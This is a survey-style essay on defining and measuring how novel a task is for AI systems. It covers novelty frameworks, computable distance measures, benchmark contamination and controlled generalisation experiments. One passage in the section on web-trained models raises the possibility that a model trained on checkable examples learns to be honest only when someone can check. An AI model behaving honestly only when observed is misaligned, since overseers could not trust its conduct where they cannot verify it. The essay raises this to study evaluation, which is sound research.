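### One sum, several kinds of novelty

Even within a fixed scope, the same task can be new to one party and old to another. An example is the sum 58 + 36 in base nine, where a column carries at nine instead of ten. In the right-hand column, 8 + 6 makes fourteen, or one nine and five left over. In the next column, 5 + 3 plus the carried 1 makes nine, so the answer is 105.

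A sum in base nine is new to a child who has only done ordinary sums, but not to the child's teacher. Suppose a developer writes a calculator program that can work in any base but never runs it in base nine. The sum is then new to the program but not to its developer, so a correct answer shows system-centric generalisation but not developer-aware generalisation. A task can also be new to a language model's developers but not to the model. If a hobbyist once posted an odd variant of addition online, the model may have trained on the post without any of its developers knowing that the variant existed.

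A task can also be new in different respects. If two random forty-digit numbers are added in base nine, almost certainly nobody has done that sum before, but only the digits are new. For someone who can carry in base ten and count in base nine, but has never carried in base nine, 58 + 36 in base nine is a new combination of familiar skills. The rule itself would be new if a carry went two columns to the left instead of one, which would make the base-nine answer 185. The sum would still be written the same way as the ordinary base-ten one, whose answer is 94.

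A task that is new to everyone can therefore be less demanding than one that is new only to some people. Nobody has done the forty-digit sum before, but anyone who knows the procedure can do it with patience. Base nine is harder for the child, even though it is centuries old. A test maker's promise that the questions have never been published rules out stored answers, but a stored method could still solve every question.

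How we record what a learner has met also matters. *Towards a Formal Creativity Theory* (Espírito Santo, Wiggins and Cardoso, 2024) defines novelty using formal learning theory, the mathematical study of what a learner can work out from examples. The paper argues that novelty is in general neither necessary nor sufficient for transformational creativity, in which an agent changes the space of ideas it searches instead of finding something new inside it. Novelty becomes necessary, it argues, if we describe the agent's past as a set of items instead of a sequence of experiences. A likely reason is that a sequence records repetitions and order, and a learner can change its mind when it meets an old item again. Likewise, a system being tested may keep its methods when it meets new material, or change them when it meets old material.

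### Boult's framework

Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty*, give these distinctions a more exact form. They separate the world, what an agent can observe of it, and the agent's own response. They also keep a record of every state of the world that the agent has experienced, whether or not the agent remembers it. A state *w* is a world novelty if

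the smallest *D*(*v*, *w*), over all past states *v*, is greater than δ,

where *D* measures how different two states are for the purposes of the task and δ is a threshold. In other words, even the closest past state is too different. An observation novelty meets the same condition when *D* compares only what the agent could observe. An agent novelty is an input that the agent itself fails to match to anything it knows, or flags as new.

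The three do not always occur together. If the world changes in a way the agent's sensors don't register, the novelty is imperceptible. If a faulty transmission garbles a familiar scene, the input is new although the world is not. Boult and colleagues call this faux novelty. If the agent treats a new state as an old one, it has ignored the novelty, which may or may not do harm.

They add a second quantity, regret, to track harm. Regret is how much worse the agent did than it would have done with the best available action. They illustrate it with CartPole, a standard simulation in which a program pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced. The program receives four numbers: the cart's position and speed, and the pole's angle and rate of turning. It is not given gravity, the length of the pole or the strength of its push. The researchers built an agent that simulates both pushes and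 picks the better one. They fixed its internal model to one set of values for these three properties and ran it in worlds with other values.

Changing the strength of the push made the agent's predictions wrong, and the error grew with the size of the change. But over a wide range of changes, the agent balanced the pole as well as before. The same was true of reasonable changes to gravity. By contrast, the agent did worse as a steady sideways force on the cart grew stronger. In this small simulation, a large novelty could be harmless because the best push in the old world was usually still the best push in the new one. The agent could not adapt, since its model never changed, so coping with a new situation does not show that a system has adapted to it.

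Regret also has two versions, one based on everything in the world and one based only on what the agent could observe. Boult and colleagues use the term "nuisance novelty" for cases where the two differ significantly. In the base-nine example, suppose a tester writes "58 + 36" on a card, doesn't mention the base, and marks 105 as correct. Someone who answers 94 is marked wrong, even though 94 was the best answer given what was on the card. This failure doesn't measure the person's ability to generalise, so Boult and colleagues want evaluations to avoid such cases or allow for them in the scoring.

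The framework doesn't solve Goodman's problem, because someone still has to supply *D* and δ, and Boult and colleagues accept that there are infinitely many theories of novelty for any one task. They also warn against deciding too confidently in advance what matters to a task, since a new state may affect it in unforeseen ways. But the framework does force testers to write their choices down and to separate how new a task is from how badly a system did on it.

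### Models trained on much of the web

In CartPole, the researchers know every value in both the old world and the new one, but nobody knows this much about a large language model's training data and the tasks it meets later. Researchers call an input out of distribution if it comes from a different source or rule than the training data. For simple systems, this is fairly clear. If a network learns a curve from inputs between 0 and 10, an input of 20 lies outside that range, but text has no such scale to measure against.

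In an online discussion about training language models, one participant said they had been asking researchers for a couple of years how to tell what is inside or outside a model's distribution, and had not received a good answer. The former neural-network researcher who had started the discussion replied that they didn't know either and doubted that anyone did. Both thought the distinction had some meaning. The participant could name inputs that seemed clearly inside and others that seemed clearly outside, but had no general method for classifying the rest.

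The researcher gave the example of a network that learns to recognise forks. If its training pictures show forks with three and five tines, a four-tined fork falls in a gap between known cases. A six-tined fork lies outside the training range on one dimension and inside it on all the others. A two-tined wooden fork, seen from below through a glass table, lies far outside it. We can make these judgements because we can list the dimensions: tines, material, angle and light. There is no agreed list for a language model. Its internal representations have thousands of dimensions, and another participant pointed out that our sense of "near" and "between" comes from two or three dimensions and misleads us in thousands.

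The researcher also raised a case similar to grue, in which developers train a model to be honest using examples where someone can always check the answer. The examples fit both "be honest" and "be honest when someone can check" equally well. A situation in which nobody can check is familiar under the first rule but new under the second, and the examples alone don't determine which rule the model has learned.

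A model's perplexity on a text is an unreliable test of whether a task is new. Perplexity is low when the model gave each successive word a high probability, and high when it gave the words low probabilities. The participant who had been asking around suggested calling a task new if its perplexity is high, but immediately called this tautological, because the inputs outside the distribution would then be those the model isn't familiar with. The test can also give the wrong answer. A random string of letters has extremely high perplexity, but "copy out this string" is an old and easy task. The sum with the strange carry rule is written in ordinary words and digits, but its rule is new.

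Defining a system's new tasks as the ones it fails is worse. Suppose one system solves 70 of 100 tasks and another solves 95. Under this definition, both have a generalisation power of zero, because neither solves any of its new tasks. People can easily adopt this definition without noticing. When a model solves a task that its critics had called new, they may conclude that the task must have been in the training data after all. Sometimes it was, but they need evidence other than the model's success.

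Surprise can still be useful if it belongs to a system other than the one being tested. The distance that Boult and colleagues use in CartPole is a kind of surprise, since it measures how wrong the predictions of an agent from the old world are in the new one. They compute it with a reference agent, so another system's performance doesn't affect how new the situation is considered. But the result depends on the reference agent, as they acknowledge.

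### "Strong generalisation"

*Value generalisation Theory of Change* (Stuart Armstrong, 2026) outlines a research programme to build AI systems that can extend human values to situations nobody has met before. Armstrong's case for it starts from what he calls strong generalisation, the mix of abilities that lets people work and plan in new situations without losing track of what is going on. He thinks today's language models lack it.

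Armstrong argues that people generalise largely by instinct, so they can't say how they do it and don't notice whether another entity does it too. Without a definition, he says, researchers can at best collect examples of the ability in a benchmark. Developers then train models until they pass, and the models pass by using the simplest pattern that works, which is not strong generalisation. This would explain why models do so well on tests of long, complicated tasks but, in his view, do less well in the real world.

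Armstrong demonstrates this with a variation on an old story, in which Plato defined man as a featherless biped and Diogenes answered by producing a plucked chicken. He gave the model Claude Fable 5 a version in which a scientist defines humans by their upright stance and lack of natural clothing. A listener then grabs "one of his fellows" by the neck and says that this fellow, being small, pale and a bit stupid, is not a real human. The model's answer identified the allusion to Diogenes but still treated the fellow as a human, without raising the possibility that he was the chicken. A commenter objected that onlookers in the room would see a chicken, whereas the model had only a few misleading words to go on. The objection is fair, and it makes the case close to a nuisance novelty. But the words also contained a clue, the allusion to Diogenes, which the model had identified.

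Armstrong is right about any fixed set of examples, since developers can prepare for it, but this doesn't rule out every measure. He is looking for the process that people use, which nobody can yet describe. Generalisation power concerns which tasks a system can handle, and we can measure that without knowing the process, just as people could time runners before anyone understood muscles.

His claim about simple patterns is also weaker when the tasks are new. A pattern that fits last year's benchmark may be useless on tasks people write this year with different rules. If a pattern kept working however the tasks changed, we would need a reason to deny that this was generalisation. A definition of generalisation could provide that reason, but Armstrong says we don't have one.

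His own view also relies on evidence from performance. He infers that language models lack strong generalisation from the way they fail outside their benchmarks, and he couldn't do this if people were really unable to recognise its presence or absence. He also allows that future systems might show signs of the ability, and he lists new benchmarks among the things his programme should produce.

In discussion, Armstrong described two camps. One holds that AI skills keep improving and will eventually be good enough. The other holds that developers only patch each failure as it appears, and that new situations will keep producing new failures. He remarked that both camps can point to the evidence as strong confirmation, which is true for benchmarks that developers have seen. Testing systems on tasks that nobody has yet patched would help to show which camp is right. If developers are only patching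 failures, success on these tasks should stay low while scores on the old tasks rise.

Part of his worry still applies. People who write new tasks rely on the same instincts, which they can't describe, so their tasks may share something that none of them notices and a model can exploit. Goodman would expect this, since any collection of tasks is alike in some respect. Using several independent groups of task writers would lower the risk, but no list of features can rule out a resemblance nobody has thought of.

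## Estimating how far a task lies from what a system knows

Nobody can compute generalisation difficulty, Chollet's measure of how much of a solution is still missing after training. Since 2021, researchers have proposed several computable distances. Each replaces the shortest program in Chollet's definition with something easier to handle, such as a diagram of the solution, a compressed file or a sample of winning moves. For language models, researchers also search the training text for passages that resemble the test items.

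### The g-index

*Towards A Measure of General Machine Intelligence* (Venkatasubramanian, Kar and colleagues, 2021) requires every solution to be a program in one simple language. Each program is a diagram of nodes joined by arrows that carry data between them. Each node has a type, such as "open a browser tab" or "write to a file", and a few settings. The system being tested must turn an English instruction into such a diagram. Its score, the g-index, rises with performance and with the distance between the test and training tasks, and falls with the number of training examples and the computing power used.

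To compare two diagrams, a computer finds the largest part they have in common: a set of nodes of the same types with the same arrows between them. Each matching pair of nodes gets a weight *w*, the share of their settings that agree. If the diagrams have *m* and *n* nodes, their distance is

Δ = 1 − (sum of all *w*)² / (*m* × *n*).

Identical programs have a distance of 0, and programs with nothing in common have a distance of 1. One of the paper's programs uses 9 nodes to search Google and collect the results. Another uses 12 nodes to do the same and save the results to a spreadsheet file. If the longer program contains all of the shorter one with the same settings, the nine pairs of nodes have a weight of 1 each, and the distance is 1 − 81/108 = 0.25. If one pair agrees on only half its settings, the weights total 8.5 and the distance is 0.33. The paper reports a distance of 0.297 between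 these two kinds of task, and 0.986 between a Google search and automatic replies on the messaging app Telegram.

The "domain distance" of a new task is its distance from the nearest training task, so the other tasks the system has practised don't affect it. A system that has learned to search and, separately, to save files is as far from the search-and-save task as one that has only learned to search.

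The distance also depends on what counts as one node. The language lets users pack any process into a new node, so someone could turn the nine-node search into a single node. The shorter program would then have one node and the longer program would have four, which gives a distance of 1 − 1/4 = 0.75 instead of 0.25. The tasks would be the same, and a system that could search would still only have to add the saving step.

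Venkatasubramanian and colleagues further trained four language models, three sizes of GPT-2 and one of GPT-Neo, on 16 kinds of task, then tested them on new examples of the same kinds. The test tasks had an average domain distance of only 0.09, so the experiment provides no evidence about distant tasks. Even at this short range, something other than distance made some tasks harder than others. The best average result was perfect on 12 kinds of task, and the other four had the longest programs.

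The smallest model had the highest g-index, 7,903. A GPT-2 model over four times its size performed slightly better but had a lower g-index, 6,390, because it had used twice as many examples and 46 times as much computation. All four models had already learned from large amounts of text, but the researchers gave this prior knowledge the same negligible weight for each model.

A more serious fault is that the formula adds up credit for every kind of training task, and the credit grows as exp(10 × distance). For a new Google search, practice on Google searches is at a distance of 0.031 and contributes about 1.4 units, while the same amount of practice on Telegram replies contributes about 19,100. Nearly all the credit therefore comes from irrelevant training, even if the system has practised the test task directly. Using only the nearest training task would avoid this.

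### Representation Edit Distance

Alspector (2021), in *Representation Edit Distance as a Measure of Novelty*, compares an agent's model of the world before and after it adapts. He divides this model into a representation, such as a network of facts, and a program that uses it to make predictions. The program stays about the same size, so he counts only the representation. In its simplest form, the Representation Edit Distance is

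RED = (compressed length after − compressed length before) / compressed length after.

The "before" version is the best representation the agent's training could have given it. Alspector proposes RED as a computable stand-in for Chollet's developer-aware generalisation difficulty. If an agent's representation takes up 800 kilobytes before a novelty and 1,000 after, RED is 0.2.

His main example is the coronavirus pandemic. At first, knowing that the disease was infectious was enough to justify quarantine and hand-washing. Developing a vaccine required knowing the virus's genome and the shape of its proteins. The virus was therefore much less novel for the task of limiting its spread than for the task of developing a vaccine.

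A difference in length misses facts that the agent has to replace. If 200 kilobytes of wrong facts give way to 200 kilobytes of correct ones, RED is 0. Alspector also describes a distance that avoids this by compressing the two versions together:

distance = (length of both together − shorter length) / longer length.

If each version compresses to 1,000 kilobytes and both together to 1,200, the distance is 0.2. But ordinary compression programs mostly look for repeated strings, so they could miss that two neural networks do the same thing if one stores its numbers in a different order.

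RED also needs the "after" version of the representation, so someone must already have one that copes with the novelty. Alspector explains how one might apply the measure to networks of facts, fitted curves and neural networks, but he reports no experiments and says the idea still needs testing.

### Predicting difficulty in advance

In *Measuring Difficulty of Novelty Reaction* (2022), Nikonova, Xue and colleagues estimate how hard a novelty will be for an agent that has not yet met it. They made 12 changes to Science Birds, a copy of the video game Angry Birds in which the player wins a level by destroying all the pigs. For each change, they had 50 agents play at random, with and without the change, and recorded the winning sequences of actions.

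The distance increases if fewer sequences win after the change, and if the new winning sequences are unlike the old ones. It can be negative, because some changes create more ways to win. A change counted as easy if its distance was 0 or less, medium if it was up to 0.3, and hard above that. Agents designed to handle novelty then played more than 1,000 levels per change.

The agents passed 39% of levels on average with the easy changes, 39% with the medium ones and 22% with the hard ones. The method separated the hard changes from the rest but barely separated easy from medium. Nikonova and colleagues acknowledge two misclassified changes, but the individual results are more mixed than that. Two medium changes lowered the pass rate by 17 and 19 percentage points, while two hard ones lowered it by only 10 and 13. Across all 12 changes, the correlation between distance and the change in pass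 rate is about −0.70. Without the largest fall and the one rise, the correlation across the remaining ten is about −0.26, which is weak evidence.

The method correctly gives a low figure to harmless novelties, such as the changes to gravity that Boult and colleagues tried in CartPole, because the old solutions still work. But it works only if random play can find solutions. Random agents can hit a pig by luck, but they would almost never complete a task requiring a hundred correct steps in a row. The method also compares two versions of a world without considering what an agent has learned, so every agent gets the same prediction.

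### How much inductive bias a task demands

Many rules can fit the same training data, and a learner's inductive bias is whatever leads it to some of these rules over others. For example, some image networks are built to recognise a cat wherever it appears in the picture. Boopathy, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Model-agnostic Measure of Generalization Difficulty*, measure how much inductive bias a task demands:

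bits needed = −log₂(share of the rules fitting the training data that also do well on the test).

In the earlier example of labelled points on a line, all four possible labellings of points 1 and 2 fit the training data, but only one is right, so the task requires 2 bits. The measure depends on the task and its training data, not on the model used.

Nobody can list the rules for real tasks, so Boopathy and colleagues take a vast set of mathematical functions, excluding only those that vary too rapidly, and estimate what fraction of them would do well on the task. To make this possible, they treat the examples of each class as points on a sphere. Their estimates put standard image tests in the expected order, from handwritten digits up to ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, at about 10⁴¹ bits. They estimate about 10¹⁴⁵ bits for a task with simple handwritten characters, in which the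 system sees one example of each of 20 characters and must then recognise new ones. This figure is so much higher because the input is a whole set of images, and the number of bits grows exponentially with the number of ways the input can vary.

These figures cannot be the amount of knowledge designers put into their models, because a model with a billion 32-bit numbers takes up only 3.2 × 10¹⁰ bits. Boopathy and colleagues explain that the set of functions is enormous and that the result depends critically on the limit on rapid variation. They don't claim that the measure is precise. On ImageNet, it gives a simple linear classifier 84% as many bits as the best modern network they list, so most of the bits seem to rule out functions that no reasonable model would produce.

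Even when used only to rank tasks, the measure tracks something other than novelty. Boopathy and colleagues suggest adding random noise to inputs as a general way to make a task more demanding. A noisy photograph of a dog may be harder to classify, but classifying it requires no new concept.

A follow-up by Boopathy, Yue and colleagues (2024), *Towards Exact Computation of Inductive Bias*, makes the set of candidate models an explicit part of the definition. The researchers sample models that fit the training data, measure their test errors, and fit a curve to those errors to estimate how rare a good model is. ImageNet requires fewer bits if the candidates are all specialised image networks than if they include neural networks of every kind. When good models are rare, the estimate depends heavily on the curve, because a thousand samples can directly reveal only models that occur about once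 in a thousand cases, or 10 bits, and estimates for anything rarer are extrapolated.

### Later measures

A more recent measure is closer to Chollet's original idea. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) defines a task's complexity as the length of the shortest program that reaches a target score, then measures how much shorter the program can be when it can use a trained language model. On mathematical reasoning, translation and instruction following, strong results often required programs of megabytes to gigabytes when the model had only learned to predict text. After post-training, which teaches a model to behave as an assistant, less than a kilobyte was enough.

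The length of the shortest program that gets a particular model to a target score measures how far the task lies from what that model knows, which the g-index and the Science Birds method do not measure. Any estimate of this length is only an upper limit, since it comes from the shortest program anyone has found. If nobody can find a program that reaches the score, the task may be far from what the model knows, or the search may have been poor.

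Other recent work describes distance in terms of the parts of a task. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) breaks tasks into elements and the transformations applied to them, and derives a novelty score from both. *The Generalization Spectrum* (2026) uses five steps: the training problem itself, versions in a new format, versions with a new story, problems that share only a family with it, and problems with no deliberate link to it. In *Knowledge transfer between simple discrete worlds* (2026), difficulty depends on how many and which rules the researchers leave out of training. These scales are easy to understand, but they work best when the tester also controls the training.

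### Searching the training text

Outside testers usually get a language model after its training is finished. If the developers publish the training text, testers can search it for the test items. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) describes an exact-match search index that can be as small as 26% of the size of the text. The paper uses this index to track how many benchmark items appear in collections of web pages.

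Exact search misses an item if a single character has changed. *WinoWhat* (2025) uses a more tolerant method to check 1,267 items from WinoGrande, a test of common sense. For each item, it finds the longest run of words that also occurs in the training text, extracts the passages around it, and uses a language model to check whether they contain the full sentence. This method finds copies that differ by a few characters but misses paraphrases. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026) describes a search that also accepts similar wording, and lists 36 benchmark items that only this search flagged, each checked by hand.

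Finding a test question in a model's training data doesn't show how much it helped the model. *Gaperon* (2025) compares scores on questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, that do and don't appear in OLMo-2's training data. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model scored 6.2 percentage points higher on the questions that appear there, but other models also tended to do better on them. On science and mathematics questions, the gap was 10.9 points for Llama-3.1-8B, which comes from a different developer, and 5.8 for OLMo-2. The other models may have trained on the same web pages, or questions that circulate online may be easier. To separate these explanations, researchers have to run an experiment in which they add the questions to the training data.

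### Soft contamination

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) combined a search with such an experiment in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*. They searched for "semantic duplicates", which are training items worded differently from a test item but similar enough in substance that learning to solve one is enough to solve the other. For example, if a test problem asks for a program that flattens a nested list, a different program in the training data that does the same is a semantic duplicate. They call the presence of such items "soft contamination".

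One study searched about 260 gigabytes of training data from Olmo 3, a model whose training data is public. The search covered all of the post-training data and a 1% sample of the text used earlier in training. A program converted every passage and test item into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar content close together. For each test item, a language model then judged 100 close matches from each of five datasets, and a second model checked the pairs the first had flagged.

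Every problem in MBPP, a set of basic programming exercises, had at least one semantic duplicate, and so did 76% of the problems from CodeForces, a programming contest site. Developers' usual filters, which look mainly for shared strings of text, together caught only 11% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.6% of the MBPP ones.

The 76% is less certain than the 100%. In a manual check, the first judge wrongly flagged up to 5.5% of pairs that were not duplicates. At that rate, if errors were independent, comparing each test item with 100 unrelated passages would produce at least one false alarm for more than 99% of items, so the result depends heavily on the second judge. The MBPP result is more reliable because 40% of the sampled matches were duplicates. The figures could also be too low, because the first judge missed 30% of the CodeForces pairs in which one problem was part of the other,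 and the search left out 99% of the earlier text. Spiesberger and colleagues therefore regard their figures as lower limits.

For the experiment, they split each of three tests in half and trained Olmo 3 on duplicates of one half, with worked solutions. They tested it on both halves and on a related test. MuSR contains reasoning problems told as stories, and ZebraLogic contains logic puzzles. The table gives accuracy in per cent, as a range where they tried several kinds of rewording.

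| Test | Added training items | Practised half | Other half | Related test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | none | – | 66.0 | 28.3 |
| MuSR | exact duplicates | 87.9 | 87.3 | 27.7 |
| MuSR | semantic duplicates | 85.7–87.5 | 86.0–87.9 | 28.3–29.8 |
| ZebraLogic | none | – | 36.9 | 50.1 |
| ZebraLogic | exact duplicates | 48.4 | 43.4 | 49.5 |
| ZebraLogic | semantic duplicates | 28.0–39.2 | 28.4–36.8 | 49.3–50.7 |
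| MBPP | none | – | 46.4 | 55.3 |
| MBPP | exact duplicates | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
| MBPP | semantic duplicates | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |

On MuSR, the model improved by about 20 points on problems for which it had seen no duplicate. A search for duplicates of each item would have missed this, because those problems were familiar to the model only through others of the same kind. Training on the non-duplicate passages closest to MuSR problems made little difference, so a similar subject was not enough to produce the improvement.

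Spiesberger and colleagues call a gain shallow if it reaches the rest of a test but not related tests. The evidence that the gains were shallow is weaker. Olmo 3 was close to guessing on the test related to MuSR, so its reasoning could have improved without raising its score there. The test related to ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, asks science questions. Semantic duplicates of MBPP problems also raised the score on a second programming test by almost 12 points, which suggests the model learned something more widely useful. The worked solutions came from a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, and solutions from a better teacher led to larger gains, so part of the improvement may come from learning the teacher's method.

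The ZebraLogic results are also hard to interpret because Olmo 3's original training data contained exact copies of about half the test. The developers have since corrected this.

A second experiment used a more realistic amount of contamination. From the MBPP search, Spiesberger and colleagues estimated that about 4 in 10,000 training examples duplicate any given test item. They trained three models on 10,000 ordinary examples, then trained fresh copies on the same set with 500 examples replaced by reworded MuSR problems, four for each problem in one half of the test. After ten passes through the data, the contaminated versions scored 10 to 11 points higher than the clean ones on the other half, whose problems were not in the training data. For Olmo 3, part of the gap arose because the clean version got worse between the fifth and tenth pass. The contamination rate also came from MBPP because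 the search found no natural duplicates of MuSR, so the experiment estimates what would happen if MuSR problems were as common in training data as basic programming exercises.

### Choices of representation and closed data

All these methods depend on someone's choice of representation, as Goodman's argument about similarity would lead us to expect. The g-index depends on the chosen set of nodes, and the inductive-bias measure depends on the chosen set of candidate functions. In corpus search, the embedding determines which passages are retrieved, and the definition of a duplicate determines which of them count. For example, flattening a list is a standard programming exercise. If it appeared in the training data, one tester could call that contamination, while another could call it ordinary knowledge of programming. They would then disagree about how new the test was, even though they agreed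 on what the training data contained.

Outsiders can't establish what a model was trained on if its training data are closed. Spiesberger and colleagues could search Olmo 3's data because its developers had published them, but they could not do the same for the two Qwen models in their second experiment. They warn against concluding that Olmo 3 is unusually contaminated, since its duplicates were found because its data are public, and other models' data are not. A developer of a closed model can report that it has filtered out the test items, but if its filters work like the ones in this study, at least 89% of the semantic duplicates would remain.

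## Experiments that vary novelty step by step

Researchers who cannot search a model's training data can create novelty themselves. They pick a skill, check that a model has it, and then change the task in controlled steps that still require the same skill. They score the model separately at each step. Two models might both solve 90% of the familiar tasks, but one might solve 85% of the tasks one step away and the other only 40%.

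Early experiments of this kind on large language models raised novelty by only one step. Counterfactual tasks, which researchers tried on GPT-4 in 2023, keep a familiar procedure but change one of its rules, for example by using base nine instead of base ten for addition. *Quantifying Generalization Complexity for Large Language Models* (Qi, Luo and colleagues, 2024) recounts that GPT-4 did worse on the changed tasks than on the ordinary ones but better than chance, so it seemed to rely partly on memorised patterns and partly on more general skills. Obfuscated Blocksworld kept the rules of a classic planning puzzle about stacking blocks but replaced the names of the moves with unrelated words. These tests are now mainly of historical interest, since the reasoning models that appeared from late 2024 did much better on similar ones.

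### Models trained from scratch

*Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* gives the researchers the most control. They trained small language models from scratch on strings of letters, using two operations. The first replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. The second moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. Each task applies two operations in a row, and the model has to write the intermediate string as well as the answer, which is called chain of thought.

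The table shows how the models did as the test became less like their training. Edit distance is the number of single-character changes needed to correct the output, scaled so that 0 means no errors.

| Test | Whole output correct | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of operations from training | 100% | 0 |
| New pair of practised operations | 0.01% | 0.13 |
| One practised and one new operation | 0% | 0.17 |
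| Only new operations | 0% | 0.30 |

How sudden the decline looks depends on the scoring rule. If only a perfect output counts, the score drops almost to zero at the first step and stays there, whereas edit distance shows a more gradual decline.

The last two rows are weak evidence about generalisation. A model trained only on the first operation has had no chance to learn what the second one does, so any learner would have to guess. This is close to what Boult and colleagues call a nuisance novelty. The second row is a fairer test, because the model has practised both operations and only the pairing is new.

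Suppose a model in that row has practised every pair except the first operation applied twice. Starting from APPLE, it should write NCCYR and then APPLE again, because moving each letter 13 places twice goes once round the alphabet. The models always wrote the intermediate string correctly but almost never got the final answer right. According to the paper, they continued as in the most similar pair they had practised, which here would give CCYRN.

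Models also made the opposite error when they were trained on one order of the two operations and tested on the other. Both orders give the same result, so APPLE becomes CCYRN either way, but the intermediate strings differ. The models always gave the right answer but never the right intermediate string, so scoring only the answers would have shown perfect generalisation.

The paper concludes that chain-of-thought reasoning is "a brittle mirage" outside the training distribution. The models failed on new operations when they had no experience of them, but picked them up quickly after further training on as little as 0.015% of the unseen data. The paper takes this as a sign that the models depend on having seen similar patterns. But learning from little information counts in a system's favour under Chollet's definition, and by that standard the models adapted well.

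The paper also offers a theorem. If each wrong answer counts as 1 and each right answer as 0, then with high probability

test error ≤ training error + 2Δ + a term that shrinks as training data grow.

Here Δ is the total variation distance between the training and test data. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have no items in common. When none of the test pairs appeared in training, Δ is 1 and the theorem only limits the error to about 2, which is true of any error rate. An upper limit also cannot show that a system must do badly on tasks far from its training data, so the conclusion rests on the experiments.

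Results from small models trained on letter strings may not hold for large ones. The researchers tested models from 62,000 to 3 billion parameters and found similar patterns. They also gave further training to two existing language models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, and saw similar trends. These tests address the difference in size, but they are weaker evidence about the difference in training variety. The small models had practised only a few pairs of operations. A large model has read about many procedures in many combinations, and it may have learned from them how to combine new ones. Further training on a narrow set of exercises could suppress that ability. The researchers accept that letter strings may not capture the variety of natural language.

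### Distance from one training problem

*The Generalization Spectrum* starts with an already extensively trained model and measures how far the benefit of extra training spreads. The researchers took 64 programming-contest problems and built or selected four test problems for each, each less similar to the original than the last. They then taught Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a small reasoning model, in three ways. In supervised fine-tuning, it learned to imitate worked solutions. In reinforcement learning, it wrote its own programs and received a reward when they passed the tests. In the third method, the researchers put a solved example in the prompt and left the model unchanged.

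More training usually improves both recall and transfer, which makes methods hard to compare. The researchers therefore compared the two trained versions at points in training when both solved about the same share of the original problems. The table gives success rates in per cent at one such point.

| Test problem | No extra training | Imitation | Reward | Example in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
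| Original, in Python | 26 | 61 | 60 | 65 |
| Same problem, in C++ | 24 | 41 | 54 | 57 |
| Same problem, new story | 29 | 31 | 38 | 63 |
| Same family of algorithm | 24 | 19 | 33 | 17 |
| No deliberate link | 22 | 22 | 35 | 10 |

Training by imitation and training by reward give similar results on the original problems but not on the variations. After imitation, nearly all the improvement disappears when the problem has a new story. The model had learned to choose the right kind of algorithm for the original wording, but with the new story it chose wrongly almost as often as before training, which suggests that it had been recognising the text. Compilation failures also contributed to the drop in C++. On average, 17.6% of the imitation-trained model's C++ programs failed to compile, against 5.5% after training by reward, so imitating Python had interfered with its C++.

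The problems also get harder with distance. Their average contest rating rises from 1,706 for the originals to 2,076 for the unrelated ones. But the model without extra training (first column) solves between 22% and 29% at every step, so the added difficulty can explain only a small part of the fall in the other columns.

The paper's conclusion that transfer decays with distance holds for the first steps but is less clear beyond them. Training by reward added about 9 points on problems from the same family and 13 on unrelated ones. With 64 problems at each step, that difference could be chance, but the results don't show that sharing a family helped. The gain at the far end looks like a general improvement at contest programming. The advantage of reward over imitation at the far end is also uncertain. It disappeared when the researchers used 256 training problems and when they used a different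 model with 8 billion parameters, although the advantage at the near steps remained.

In another comparison from the study, adding hints to the problems during reinforcement learning made the model learn faster but generalise less far. It reached the 60% level after 60 or 70 training steps instead of 170. At that level, it did about as well on near problems as the model trained without hints, but worse on distant ones.

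### Three kinds of change in mathematics

*OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025) divides novelty into three kinds, based on the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden's account of creativity, rather than placing it all on a single scale of distance. It uses 40 problem generators across six areas of mathematics, which let the researchers control exactly which problems a model is trained on.

An exploratory change gives a larger case of the same problem. In training, the model counts the rectangles whose sides lie along the sides or diagonals of a regular octagon. In the test, it counts them in a figure with twelve sides.

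A compositional change requires the model to combine two skills it was trained on separately. In one example, it is trained to find the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers and, separately, to find the roots of polynomials. The test is to find the greatest common divisor of *x*⁵ + *x*³ − *x*² − 1 and *x*⁴ − 3*x*² − 4. The polynomials factorise into (*x*³ − 1)(*x*² + 1) and (*x*² − 4)(*x*² + 1), so the answer is *x*² + 1.

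A transformative change makes the practised method useless or very slow. In training, the model counts the five-letter words that can be made from three *c*'s, two *a*'s and two *t*'s, which it can do by going through the cases. In the test, it must count the words of length *n* that can be made from *n* − 1 copies each of three letters. Here it is better to subtract the impossible strings from the total. Three letters give 3^*n* strings of length *n*, and the only impossible ones are the three that repeat a single letter throughout, so the answer is 3^*n* − 3.

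Sun and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with 7 billion parameters, on 1,000 problems for each setting. The model handled exploratory changes best. After training on the two lowest levels of complexity in one type of logic puzzle, its accuracy rose by 61 percentage points on those levels and by 53 on harder puzzles. In geometry, the gains were 31 and 8 points. For highest common factors, training on the two lowest levels raised accuracy at level three only from 6% to 10%. Accuracy at level five stayed at 3%, even when training covered the first four levels.

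Compositional changes brought much smaller gains. The model's accuracy on one skill on its own rose by nearly 70 points, but accuracy on combined problems usually rose by a few points or not at all. Accuracy on the two best pairings rose by 7.5 and 15 points. On transformative problems, accuracy mostly stayed near zero. The one clear gain, of 10 points, came from simple cases that the old method could still solve.

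Sun and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning strengthens familiar methods but does little to produce new ones. Their results support this for a small model and 1,000 practice problems. The results are weaker evidence about methods that are new to the model itself, because the model already solved 70% of the supposedly transformative problems about the rank of a matrix before this training. Training then raised its score on the ordinary matrix problems by 56 points and lowered its score on the transformative ones by 30. The transformative problems need a method that was absent from the practice set but already familiar to the model, and practising the ordinary method seems to have displaced it.

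The exploratory problems also mix novelty with difficulty, because Sun and colleagues define them by greater complexity. For highest common factors, complexity is the number of digits in the answer. A problem with a longer answer has new digits but needs no new procedure, like the earlier sum of two forty-digit numbers.

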